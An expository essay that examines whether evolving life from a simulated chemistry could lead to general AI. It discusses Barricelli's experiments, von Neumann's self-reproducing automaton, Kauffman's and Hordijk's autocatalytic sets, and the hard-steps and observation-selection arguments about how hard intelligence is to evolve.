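# Evolving intelligence from a simulated chemistry: artificial life as a route to general AI

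## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Artificial life is the study of life through systems that people make, which can be robots, mixtures of real chemicals or, as in everything that follows, computer programs. *Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015) shows that the hope of using evolution inside a computer to create both artificial life and artificial intelligence is about as old as the digital computer. In one unusually ambitious version, a programmer simulates many simple parts, with a few rules for how they react when they meet. The program runs until some combination of parts happens to copy itself. If the copies sometimes contain errors, they will differ, and evolution begins as those that copy faster or last longer crowd out the rest. If the program keeps running, the descendants may grow more complex, acquire senses and behaviour, learn, and eventually think as well as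 people do.

Nobody designs the intelligence on this plan. The programmer writes the physics and waits. Life on Earth took roughly this course, from chemistry to cells to brains, and that is the main reason to take the idea seriously. The trouble is that "keep the computer running" covers nearly the whole distance, so it helps to mark off five stages along the way:

1. **Self-replication from unorganised material.** Among parts that nobody arranged, an entity arises whose own activity produces copies of itself (a self-replicator).
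2. **Inherited variation under selection.** Copies differ, descendants inherit the differences, and some variants spread at the expense of others.
3. **Sustained growth of novelty and complexity.** New and more complex forms go on appearing, and the process does not level off.
4. **Behaviour guided by memory and learning.** An entity acts differently now because of what happened to it earlier in its own life.
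5. **General intelligence.** A system matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, which is the usual sense of "general AI".

Nobody knows how far apart these stages are, so success at an early stage is weak evidence about a later one. A report that a simulation has "created life" means little until someone works out which stage the simulation reached.

### Artificial chemistries

The simulated parts and their rules make up an artificial chemistry. The introductory page *artificial chemistries* defines this as having three components: a set of possible molecules, a set of reaction rules, and a procedure that determines which molecules meet and how the rules apply to them. The word "molecule" is used loosely, since the objects can be numbers, strings of letters or short programs.

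A chemistry small enough to run by hand needs ten slips of paper, a hat and a die. It has four types of molecule. A and B are raw material. T is a template, which consists of one A and one B joined together. H is a template with an extra A stuck to it, in other words a half-finished copy. There are three reactions:

- A + B → T, but only if a throw of the die gives a six
- T + A → H
- H + B → T + T

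Any other pair bounces apart unchanged. The procedure is to draw two slips from the hat at random, apply the rule, put the products back and repeat. If the hat starts with five As and five Bs, a random pair is an A and a B five times out of nine. The die then gives a six one time in six, so the first template takes about eleven draws to appear on average. The table shows one possible run, without the draws in which nothing happened.

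| Event | A | B | H | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A meets B, and the die shows six | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| T meets A | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| H meets B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| T meets A | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| T meets A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| H meets B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| H meets B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The first template came from a lucky throw, and templates then produced more templates, so one became two and two became four. Chemists call a substance that promotes its own production in this way an autocatalyst. Growth stops at five templates because the hat then holds no more raw material.

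A real experiment changes each of the three components. The hat is a well-mixed soup, in which any molecule can meet any other, but many researchers use a grid, where only neighbours meet. The set of molecules is usually far larger, and often infinite, as when molecules can be strings of As and Bs of any length. Nobody can then list every reaction, so the programmer needs a general recipe that works out the product of any two strings. *Open Problems in Artificial Life* (Bedau, McCaskill and colleagues, 2000) requires such a recipe for any artificial chemistry in which one might look for the origin of life, and adds that it should be simple compared with the organisms one hopes to get. Otherwise the programmer has built the result into the rules.

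Artificial chemistry differs from computational chemistry, which simulates real molecules and aims to match laboratory measurements. That realism takes a lot of computation. Bedau and colleagues estimated in 2000 that simulating one cell from its molecules upward, for as long as the cell takes to copy itself, would require at least a thousand times the volume and a trillion times the duration of the large simulations of the day, or about fifty doublings of computer performance. Artificial chemists trade realism for speed, at the risk that their invented rules lack whatever made real chemistry so fertile.

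Laboratory synthesis instead aims to make a living thing in a test tube, with a metabolism, primitive genes and perhaps a fatty membrane to hold it together. The experimenter doesn't have to build the physics, which is certainly rich enough, but cannot speed it up or rewrite it.

### Replication, mutation and selection

Replication is common, but by itself it does not lead to improvement. In *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962), Barricelli gave the example of a neutron that strikes a uranium atom and releases two or more neutrons. The neutron has reproduced, but because all neutrons are alike, fission never produces a better one. The same is true of the templates in the hat.

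Evolution also needs mutation, meaning changes that an entity passes on to its copies. Suppose the molecules in the hat are strings such as ABBA, and each string copies itself one letter at a time from loose As and Bs. Occasionally a copy gets a wrong letter and passes the mistake on to its own copies, so the population comes to contain variants that can compete.

Selection among the variants can be implicit or set by the experimenter. Under implicit selection, strings compete for loose letters and for room in the hat, and whichever strings copy fastest become common. The experimenter can instead use a fitness function, which gives each string a score. For example, after every thousand draws the experimenter might test each string on some task, duplicate the best and throw away the worst. A fitness function steers evolution, but only in a direction that the experimenter thought of. Implicit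 selection leaves the direction open, but it does not necessarily favour anything interesting. In the hat, a string of two letters needs two successful meetings to copy itself and a string of ten letters needs ten, so short strings would probably take over and the population would become simpler.

The third stage is open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new and more complex forms without levelling off. Taylor and colleagues record "unlimited evolution" as an older name for it. The stage has its own name because a world can have fully working replication, mutation and selection and still settle into a fixed state.

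### From Barricelli to the list of open problems

The first person to run into this was Nils Aall Barricelli, an Italian-Norwegian mathematical biologist. John von Neumann, whose theory of a self-reproducing automaton dates from the same period, invited him to Princeton in 1953 to use the computer von Neumann had built there, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Nils A. Barricelli*. At 10:38 on the evening of 3 March 1953, Barricelli filled a small digital world with random numbers drawn from a shuffled pack of cards, as Dyson recounts in *Barricelli's Universe*.

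Barricelli wanted to know whether mutation and selection are enough to explain evolution. In his simplest world, a row of squares holds whole numbers, each number copies itself into the next row at a distance equal to its own value, and colliding numbers combine into new ones. Variants arise and the fittest survive, but the numbers never develop into anything more complex. Barricelli thought that single genes have the same limitation. If a gene has only a few possible forms, selection can only pick the best of them. But *n* genes with two forms each, once they join into one organism, allow 2<sup>*n*</sup> varieties, which for a thousand genes is a 302-digit number. He concluded that Darwin's principle needs a second one, the association of simple replicators into larger units, which he called symbiogenesis. His 1954 paper, *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*, already contains this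 argument.

To test it, he changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only in the presence of a different number. A number *n* moves *n* squares along in the next row, to the right if it is positive and to the left if it is negative. If it lands beneath a different number *m*, a second copy of *n* appears *m* squares from where *n* began. For instance, if a 2 starts in square 0 and a 3 in square 2, the 2 moves to square 2, directly below the 3, so a second 2 appears in square 3. The 3 moves to square 5 and lands under an empty square, so no second 3 appears. When two different numbers land in the same square, the square stays empty or, under some of Barricelli's rules, receives a new number, which is a mutation.

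Barricelli filled rows by tossing coins, and groups of numbers formed that kept their pattern and reproduced it. He also saw groups exchange members, much as organisms exchange genes in sexual reproduction, and damaged groups repair one another. One parasitic pattern could not copy itself alone but flourished beside another pattern and gradually destroyed it. In the larger runs, of more than 5,000 generations in worlds of 512 squares, he reported that the groups could grow much more complex and split into species that no longer interbred. Early on, he also found that a single primitive pattern would fill the entire world within a few hundred generations. The collisions that led to mutations then stopped, and nothing further happened. Changing the mutation rule did not fix this.

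Barricelli reached the second of the five stages. He reached the first only in part, because the groups formed spontaneously but he had written the rule that copied single numbers. His reports of growing complexity are thin evidence for the third stage, because they come from very small worlds over a few thousand generations. Selection in these runs was implicit, through competition for squares. Taylor and colleagues describe how he later introduced a fitness function by letting the outcome of a game determine which organisms reproduced. He made no grand claims for this work, and warned readers in 1962 that his organisms were not alive in the ordinary sense.

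The work had less influence than it might have. In *A Commentary on Nils Aall Barricelli’s “Esempi Numerici di Processi di Evoluzione”*, Taylor and Bianchi (2026) call the 1954 paper, to the best of their knowledge, the first publication on experiments in artificial life. They attribute its obscurity partly to the Italian journal in which it appeared, which closed in 1964. In May 2026 they submitted an English translation to the journal *Artificial Life* (Taylor, 2026, *News archive*). Two months earlier, Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) reported on a workshop project in Copenhagen that took up the numerical organisms again.

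The field got its name from Christopher Langton, an American computer scientist, who wanted to study known life as one case within "life as it could be". In September 1987 he brought about 160 people to Los Alamos National Laboratory for a five-day meeting titled *An Interdisciplinary Workshop on the Synthesis and Simulation of Living Systems*. Thirteen years later, at the seventh conference in the series that followed, the participants tried to agree on what the field still had to do. Bedau and colleagues published the resulting list of fourteen open problems.

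Two of the fourteen problems mark the start and end of the route from chemistry to mind. The second problem is to achieve the transition to life in an artificial chemistry. For Bedau and colleagues, self-copying programs that emerge from random machine code would not count by themselves, because the computer already supplies a processor to execute them and a memory that keeps them apart. Separate simple molecules would have to build and maintain both the organism and its boundary. The eleventh problem is to demonstrate the emergence of intelligence and mind in an artificial living system. Bedau and colleagues expected consciousness to be the hardest thing to detect and suggested looking first for flexible behaviour in a changing environment, with increasingly sophisticated forms of it arising from increasingly poor starting conditions. Such behaviour corresponds to the fourth stage, and general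 AI requires much more.

Several of the problems in between belong to the third stage and the approach to the fourth, including what is inevitable in open-ended evolution and how organisms acquire general-purpose ways of responding to their surroundings. Bedau and colleagues thought significant progress on the first ten was possible within a decade. Two decades later, according to *Artificial life* (2021), a paper on self-replicating systems, nobody had solved any of the fourteen. Bedau and colleagues also regarded the field as a science first and an engineering discipline second, and an artificial chemistry can teach biologists a great deal about the origin of life without bringing general AI any closer.

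### Three versions of the proposal

Proposals to evolve intelligence in a computer differ in where they start. The full version starts from chemistry. The programmer supplies molecules, reactions and a random initial state, and evolution has to produce all five stages. Experimenters call such a run unseeded.

A less demanding version starts from a handwritten self-replicator, and such a run is called seeded. Tierra and Avida, two well-known systems of the 1990s in which short computer programs copy themselves, work like this. The programmer supplies the first stage, and the second follows almost at once if copying is imperfect. The descendants' later behavior is therefore evidence about the third stage and beyond, but not about whether a replicator would have arisen unaided.

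The least demanding version evolves only brains. The programmer builds a simulated body with senses and limbs, puts it in a world with food or rivals, and writes the rules for how it reproduces. Mutation and selection change the controller, usually a neural network (a web of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells). This work starts close to the fourth stage. It can show that evolution finds useful behaviour, or even the ability to learn, but only within a body and a way of reproducing that the programmer chose.

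There are two arguments for starting from a simulated chemistry rather than something more capable. Barricelli argued that starting from something as capable as an amoeba assumes the very thing that a theory of evolution should explain. That is decisive for a biologist, but an engineer who only wants intelligence can assume as much as is convenient. The second argument is one an engineer has to take more seriously. In most models the programmer fixes in advance what a gene is and how it acts, so evolution can only rearrange the symbols it has. Bedau and colleagues held that a proper theory of living things must let evolution create new symbols and new rules for using them. If open-ended evolution depends on that freedom, a hand-written replicator or a ready-made body may skip billions of steps at the start but limit what can evolve later. If it does not, starting from chemistry mostly wastes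 computing.

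## What the evolution of intelligence on Earth shows

Life on Earth is the only known process that has gone through all five stages. Some writers take this as evidence that engineers will soon produce intelligence too. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the case to flight, since long before anyone built an aeroplane, birds, bats and insects had shown that something heavier than air could fly. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, without a miracle. The second is that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

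### Two arguments from evolution

The step from evolution to engineers can mean two different things, which Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate. Their first version, the argument from problem difficulty, has four premises:

1. Human intelligence is a product of evolution.
2. Because evolution managed this, the task must be "non-hard" for it.
3. If so, engineers should not find it extremely difficult to build a machine as intelligent as a person.
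4. What engineers do not find extremely difficult, they will probably achieve fairly soon.

The engineers may use any method. Evolution serves only as evidence of how hard the problem is, on the assumption that a blind search would not have solved a very hard one. Premise 3 therefore needs separate support, a reason to think that people are good at this kind of problem. But if that support is strong enough to show that engineers can solve problems that would defeat blind evolution, the evolutionary record is irrelevant.

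The second version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, is closer to the proposal to start from a simulated chemistry. It keeps premises 1 and 2 and replaces the others with the claim that computers will before long be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the optimisation that natural selection performed on our ancestors. Evolution in a computer could then produce what evolution on Earth produced, including intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that computers will be fast enough that soon, even though their estimate of the work involved counts only nervous systems and leaves out biochemistry. Engineers don't need to reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy, for example, because their machines can run on electricity. A simulation that starts from chemistry cannot leave out all of this work.

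Both versions share Premise 2, which seems almost too obvious to need defending. Evolution produced intelligence on Earth, with one planet and no foresight, so it seems that producing it can't be very hard.

### The observation selection effect

Intelligence could be "extraordinarily hard" to evolve. An observation selection effect is a bias caused by the conditions needed for anyone to be present to observe. An everyday example is the feeling that you always pick the slow queue. If one of two queues takes twice as long as the other and you choose between them at random, you will spend two thirds of your total waiting time in the slow one, as the Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* shows. At a typical moment of waiting you are therefore in the slow queue, even though you were equally likely to choose either.

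The same thing can happen with planets. Shulman and Bostrom describe two scenarios. Under Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one planet with life in 10<sup>1000</sup> develops human-level intelligence. If the universe is large enough to contain some successes, every civilisation in either scenario will find that evolution produced it, because planets where evolution failed have nobody to observe the failure.

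In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, which also evolved on Earth. If sonar were absurdly hard to evolve, people would most likely find themselves on a planet without it, so the fact that bats have it is evidence that it is not. Nobody could find themselves on a planet where intelligence had failed to evolve, so the existence of people is not the same kind of evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve.

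Whether the evolution of intelligence on Earth is evidence at all depends on a dispute in philosophy. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you treat yourself as a random draw from your reference class, which is all the observers you count as being of your own kind, such as "humans" or "intelligent beings". The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, given that you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over those on which few do, other things equal.

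A thought experiment by Shulman and Bostrom shows how SSA and SIA differ. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You know this, and you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under SSA, you considered heads and tails equally likely before you saw the number. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a one in a hundred chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads rises to 100/101. Under SIA, you initially considered tails a hundred times as likely as heads because it creates a hundred times as many people. Seeing the room number exactly cancels that advantage, so heads and tails become equally likely.

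The two scenarios about intelligence can now take the place of the coin. Under SSA, with "evolved intelligent beings" as the reference class, all members of the class come from planets where intelligence evolved, whichever scenario is true, so our existence doesn't change the odds. Non-hard Intelligence predicts 10<sup>1000</sup> times as many planets with observers like us, so under SIA our existence multiplies the odds in its favour by that factor. Even if all the other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA would end up with odds of 10<sup>976</sup> to one against it.

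SIA favours a world where intelligence is fairly common but slow to evolve, because humans appeared late in Earth's history and see no sign of other civilisations. If intelligence arose quickly on nearly every planet, most civilisations would appear early in their planets' histories, and one of them might have colonised Earth before humans could evolve. Something may also prevent civilisations in the world SIA favours from spreading between stars.

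Many people find it hard to accept that one could learn all this without looking at a single fossil. Another awkward consequence of SIA is that anyone who gives any initial probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. Someone who accepts this can regard premise 2 as close to settled, at least for planets like Earth. For everyone else, the details of the fossil record matter, and two of them, when events happened and whether they happened more than once, at least partly escape the selection effect.

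### Carter's hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter pointed out in 1983 that intelligence took a large fraction of Earth's habitable lifetime to appear. It took over four billion years, and Earth will remain habitable for something like five or six billion in total before the brightening Sun makes complex life impossible. It is odd that these numbers are so close, since the first depends on mutation and selection and the second on the physics of a star. There is no obvious reason why evolution should not typically need a million years, or a million billion.

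Carter argued that intelligence typically takes much longer to evolve than the life of a star. He thought a much shorter time was unlikely because people would then have appeared much earlier, and he set aside a time close to the life of a star from the start as an implausible coincidence. On most planets, then, the star would die before intelligence evolved. On the few planets where it did evolve, the only ones with observers, it would usually evolve late in the star's life.

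He turned this into a simple model in which intelligence requires *n* hard steps in a fixed order. Once one step is complete, the next has a small constant chance of happening per unit of time. A step is hard if the average wait for it is longer than the whole habitable period. He assumed that all other evolutionary change is fast enough to ignore.

The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, illustrated the consequence with a lock-picking example. Someone has one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, and the locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. You hear only about successes. In one successful attempt, the times were 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks took clearly less time than the others, but the three hard ones took similar times, because anyone who got stuck on a lock for long did not finish. In a successful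 attempt, even a lock that takes a million years on average would have taken about 0.2 or 0.3 hours.

If a step happens at rate λ, the probability density for a wait of length *t* is λe<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. For a very hard step, λ is so small that e<sup>−λ*t*</sup> stays close to 1 throughout the habitable window, so the density is roughly λ for every wait that fits. The joint density for *n* such steps is the product of their rates, which is the same for every possible set of dates. This constant drops out when we consider only planets that succeeded, so the dates behave like *n* points placed at random on a line of length *T*. The points divide the line into *n* + 1 gaps, which by symmetry have an average length of *T*/(*n* + 1) each. The last gap is the time still left when intelligence arrives.

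Carter originally took *T* to be ten billion years, the lifetime of the Sun. About half of that remained, which fits *n* = 1. Later climate models lowered the estimate of the remaining time to about one billion years, out of a total window of five or six billion. Setting *T*/(*n* + 1) equal to one billion years gives *n* = 4 if the window is five billion years and *n* = 5 if it is six billion.

These are best fits, and the times on any single planet vary widely around the averages. The probability that all *n* points fall within the first four fifths of the line is 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>, so the more steps there were, the more surprising Earth's date would be. The table assumes a window of 5.5 billion years, with 1.1 billion years left when people appeared.

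| Hard steps | Average time left (billion years) | Share of successful planets at least as early as Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.83 | 64% |
| 4 | 1.10 | 41% |
| 7 | 0.69 | 21% |
| 12 | 0.42 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.05 | about 2 in 10 billion |

Earth's history is compatible with anywhere from one to a dozen hard steps, but not with a hundred. Shulman and Bostrom find this encouraging. If every advance had required luck, nearly all planets that produced intelligence would have done so at the very end of their habitable period. Ordinary evolution must therefore have been capable of roughly the progress we see between a handful of hard steps. The model also implies that probably no more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

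But the rates dropped out of the calculation, so it gives no information about how hard the hard steps were. A single step with one chance in 10<sup>1000</sup> would leave the same dates in the geological record as one with one chance in a hundred.

### Are the steps as hard as they look?

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, fixed the list of steps and used their dates to estimate their rates. Their main list has four transitions: the origin of life, the origin of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all plants and animals), sexual reproduction, and human intelligence. They began with no opinion on even the order of magnitude of the average wait for each transition, so they spread their initial belief evenly over powers of ten, from the few minutes a fast bacterium needs to divide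 up to 10<sup>10</sup> billion years. They then updated on the fossil dates and corrected for the fact that only planets where every transition occurred have observers.

The dates are strong evidence against very short average waits, but they don't rule out long ones, because the likelihood levels off above zero as the average wait grows. In the four-transition model, rates that would give a planet like Earth at least a 1% chance of producing intelligence in time had 18% of the probability before the update and only 0.03% after it. About 89% now goes to rates that give less than one chance in 10<sup>24</sup>, which is about one success among all the stars of the observable universe.

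These numbers depend heavily on the ceiling of 10<sup>10</sup> billion years. Fossils cannot show whether the average wait is long or absurdly long, so the more probability a model initially gives to absurdly long waits, the rarer intelligence turns out to be. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate how low the ceiling would need to be. In a model with three transitions, a ceiling of about 40 billion years still leaves only a 10% probability that a planet like Earth has better than a one in ten chance of evolving intelligence. They consider a ceiling that low unreasonable, because a transition that needs one particular combination of *N* yes-or-no elements takes about 2<sup>*N*</sup> times longer. That argument is fair if evolution had to find such combinations all at once, but much weaker if it could build them piece by piece, and nobody knows which was the case for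 most of these transitions. Their result shows that the dates of the transitions cannot be used to defend premise 2, but it doesn't measure how rare intelligence is. They also note that SIA would reverse the conclusion.

A more basic objection is that there may be no hard steps at all. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) reviews the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotic cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. These are thought improbable largely because each happened only once. Mills and colleagues reply that an event may look unique because its other instances died out. An amoeba called *Paulinella chromatophora* acquired photosynthetic structures only about 100 million years ago, independently of the much older origin of plant chloroplasts.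 Biologists know of just three species with these structures. If they had lived and died out over half a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly never have recognised a second origin. An event may also be unique because the first success prevents any others. Early life, for instance, may have outcompeted newcomers, and it later filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

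Mills and colleagues argue that people appeared late because the conditions they need arose late on Earth. People need an atmosphere with more than half of today's oxygen, which Earth has reliably had only for the last 9% of its history. Carter had written that it was hard to think of a reason for such a delay, but geologists can readily suggest one. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted his model, only to have a testable alternative.

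Both could be partly right. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, keeps the hard steps but adds periods when the next one could not yet happen because the planet was still changing in response to the last. If these delays add up to *D*, the average time left becomes (*T* − *D*)/(*n* + 1). If the window is 5.7 billion years long and people arrived four fifths of the way through it, the original model gives four steps. Delays totalling 1.5 billion years reduce that to two or three, one of which is the appearance of humans. Watson's candidates for the others are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the eukaryotic cell. He also suggests a way to test whether photosynthesis was a hard step. Oxygen soon destroys gases such as methane unless something keeps replacing them. If astronomers found oxygen and such a gas together in a planet's atmosphere, photosynthesis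 would probably have evolved there too, and it would no longer look like a hard step.

For a programmer, when the hard steps occurred matters more than how many there were. If the origin of life was one of them, an unseeded run may face the same obstacle, while a seeded run avoids it. A hard step between apes and people would threaten all three versions of the proposal, including the one that evolves only brains. Shulman considers early hard steps less relevant to AI, since engineers already have computers and do not need to invent multicellular bodies, but this doesn't help a programmer who starts from molecules. If Mills and colleagues are right, a programmer could save a lot of time by supplying the right environment from the start, but only if someone knew what environment an invented chemistry needs.

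### Crows and octopuses

The selection effect guarantees that observers will find each necessary step in their own ancestry, but not that the step evolved more than once. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same ability independently, is therefore evidence that the ability is not very hard to evolve.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large central nervous systems, memory, visual communication and tool use. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A captive crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from us about 100 million years ago, use tools and can pass the mirror test of self-recognition.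 Once simple nervous systems existed, evolution seems to have reached the fourth of the five stages, behaviour guided by memory and learning, several times.

This rules out many ways in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve, but Shulman and Bostrom also list what it leaves open. Similar behaviour can come from different machinery, and the machinery in an octopus may not lend itself to further improvement. Chess programs, for example, beat every human at chess, but their methods can't easily be extended to anything else. We also can't tell from the clever behaviour of crows alone whether birds and mammals evolved the brain circuits behind it separately or inherited the essentials from their common ancestor. If they evolved them separately, evolution produced two solutions rather than one, and the problem looks easier.

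Shared ancestry also makes it hard to detect luck that came before the lineages split. All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom treat nervous systems as having evolved only once. Eyes evolved many times in very different forms, but they all use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that were already present in the common ancestor of every animal with eyes. Some equally obscure feature of the first worms may have made large brains possible later, and that feature could have arisen by chance.

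No other living species has reached the fifth stage, but the first species to build a civilisation tends to prevent a second. Humans have occupied the niche and driven many other species to extinction, possibly including the Neanderthals, as Mills and colleagues mention. We can therefore learn little from the absence of rivals, even though the biologist Ernst Mayr emphasised that only one of some 50 billion species on Earth had evolved human intelligence. The distance between a crow's intelligence and a person's may be short or enormous. Shulman leaves three possibilities: human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a worm, there may be a hard step between clever animals and people, or the evolution of the worm's nervous system may already have been the unlikely step.

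### From one chemistry to another

All of this evidence comes from one set of physical laws. It shows that the chemistry of our universe was sufficient to produce intelligence at least once, given a planet's worth of material and several billion years. A programmer who invents an artificial chemistry chooses different laws, and the fossil record does not show whether those would suffice. Convergent evolution does not help, since octopuses and crows are made of the same kinds of molecules as people. Even SIA, which nearly guarantees that intelligence evolves readily on planets like Earth, does not guarantee the same for a world of strings and collision rules that has never contained an observer.

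Real chemistry may itself have come close to failing. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) discusses evolutionary dead ends, in which an easy change blocks a rarer one that would have led further. Its speculative example is the genetic code. Other codes may have been easier to make from the available molecules, but life based on them might have evolved more slowly or been limited in complexity. An artificial chemistry could have the same flaw if an easily formed replicator appeared early, filled the available space and evolved no further. Barricelli saw something similar when a single primitive pattern took over his entire simulated world. To design a chemistry that avoids this, a programmer would need to know which properties make further evolution possible.

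## What theory says a simulated chemistry needs

*From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, explains that von Neumann had an engineering goal. He wanted machines complex enough to solve hard scientific problems and hoped to get them through self-reproduction and evolution. But machines seem to build only things simpler than themselves, because a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it as well as the equipment to carry out that description. Each generation of machines should therefore be simpler than the last. Organisms don't get simpler with each generation, and some lineages have become far more complex.

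### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

In *The general and logical theory of automata*, a lecture from 1948, von Neumann resolved the contradiction with an imaginary machine that floats among loose parts of about a dozen kinds. It has four components:

- a constructor, which reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from loose parts
- a copier, which duplicates any description without interpreting it
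- a controller, which starts the other two in the right order
- a description of the constructor, copier and controller, in the form of a chain of parts that works like a punched tape

When the machine reproduces, the controller first starts the constructor, which follows the description to build a new constructor, copier and controller. The controller then starts the copier, which duplicates the description. Finally, the controller inserts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it.

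If the description had to describe itself, it would need to contain a second description, which would need to contain a third, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this by using the tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as data to copy. Cells use DNA, whose structure was discovered five years later, in the same two ways.

The design also allows complexity to grow. If the tape describes an extra device F as well as the basic machine, the machine reproduces and builds F too. If a copying error changes the F part of the tape, the offspring builds a different device and passes the change on, but can still reproduce. An error in the description of the constructor, copier or controller usually stops reproduction. Because the constructor can build anything the tape describes, more complex descendants need only a longer tape. The physicist Freeman Dyson saw the same pattern in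 living things, which extend their genetic instructions without redesigning their basic biochemistry.

Von Neumann concluded that machines below a minimum level of complication can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build equally or more complicated ones. In 1949 he guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts. The one self-reproducing machine he designed in detail, on a grid of squares that can each be in any of 29 states, needs about 200,000 squares, including its tape. Nobody ran it on a computer until 1995, and that version was simplified.

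This answers the claim that a program cannot produce anything more complex than what the programmer put in, but it shows only that more complex descendants are possible. Selection will favour a longer tape only if the extra device helps the machine more than copying it hinders it. The design also leaves out energy and any means of repairing damage. Von Neumann said little about how such a machine might arise, only that once one existed by accident, there would soon be many. Filling 200,000 squares at random would produce his exact pattern about once in 10<sup>292,000</sup> attempts. Many other patterns would presumably work, but an unseeded run has to start with something much simpler.

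A growing crystal is simple, but von Neumann did not count its growth as self-reproduction because, like Barricelli's neutrons, it passes on no mutations.

### Molecules that make one another

The biologist Stuart Kauffman proposed the autocatalytic set as an easier start. A catalyst is a molecule that speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. The molecules in an autocatalytic set catalyse one another's production, so none of them needs to copy itself.

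Kauffman argued that such sets become likely as the variety of molecules grows. In a simple model, molecules are strings of 0s and 1s, and each reaction joins two strings into a longer one. With up to five digits, there are 62 strings and 196 ways of forming them, or about three per string. With up to 20 digits, there are about 2.1 million strings and 37.7 million ways of forming them, or about 18 per string. If any string has one chance in 10,000 of catalysing any given reaction, the average string catalyses 0.02 reactions when the maximum length is five, 1.6 when it is ten and nearly 3,800 when it is 20. At some point catalysis becomes so common that the molecules are almost bound to include a set that makes itself.

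That argument requires molecules that each catalyse thousands of different reactions, and no real molecule does. Wim Hordijk and the mathematician Mike Steel later showed that a far lower level of catalysis is enough. According to *The Structure of Autocatalytic Sets* (2012), each string needs to catalyse only one or two reactions on average, for maximum lengths up to at least 20. This makes sense because the average string then also has one or two catalysed ways of being formed. With a maximum length of 20, a string would need only about one chance in 25 million of catalysing a given reaction. *Autocatalytic sets in polymer networks with variable catalysis distributions* (2016) describes sets that take up only a fraction of the network, whereas Kauffman expected them to include nearly all of it.

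Hordijk and Steel call such a set a RAF, for "reflexively autocatalytic and food-generated". It starts from a food set of molecules that the environment supplies. *Autocatalytic networks in cognition and the origin of culture* (2017) gives the two conditions. Every reaction in the set must have a catalyst that is food or a product of the set, and reactions within the set must be able to make every ingredient from food. Suppose the food is A and B, and the chemistry has four reactions:

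| Reaction | Catalyst |
|---|---|
| A + B → AB | ABB |
| AB + B → ABB | AB |
| AB + BA → ABBA | A |
| B + B → BB | BBA |

Nothing makes BBA, so the last reaction has no catalyst and we can cross it out. The reaction that makes ABBA has a catalyst, but nothing makes its ingredient BA, so we cross that reaction out too. The two remaining reactions satisfy both conditions and form a RAF. AB and ABB each catalyse the production of the other, though neither copies itself.

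A set of reactions can meet the definition of a RAF and still not be running. At the start there is no ABB to catalyse the first reaction, so A and B have to join once without a catalyst. *Autocatalytic Sets Extended* (2012) gives a similar case in a simulated set of eight reactions, where the string 1010 catalyses its own formation from two copies of 10, so the first 1010 has to form by chance.

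Xavier, Hordijk and colleagues (2020) also found RAFs in the metabolism of living microbes that feed on hydrogen and carbon dioxide (*Autocatalytic chemical networks at the origin of metabolism*). Those microbes have genes, however, so this is at most indirect evidence that life began with a RAF.

### How much can such a set inherit?

When a droplet containing a RAF grows and splits in two, the daughters inherit only a mixture of molecules, with no tape, so any inherited difference has to be a difference in the mixture. In a 2010 paper, Vera Vasas, Eörs Szathmáry and Mauro Santos argued that self-sustaining networks of this kind lack the ability to evolve. *Conditions for Darwinian evolution in compartmentalized autocatalytic reaction networks* (2022) describes two ways in which heredity can fail. A mixture may be so unstable that it changes before the droplet has divided a few times, or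 so stable that every disturbance fades, leaving no variants for selection to act on.

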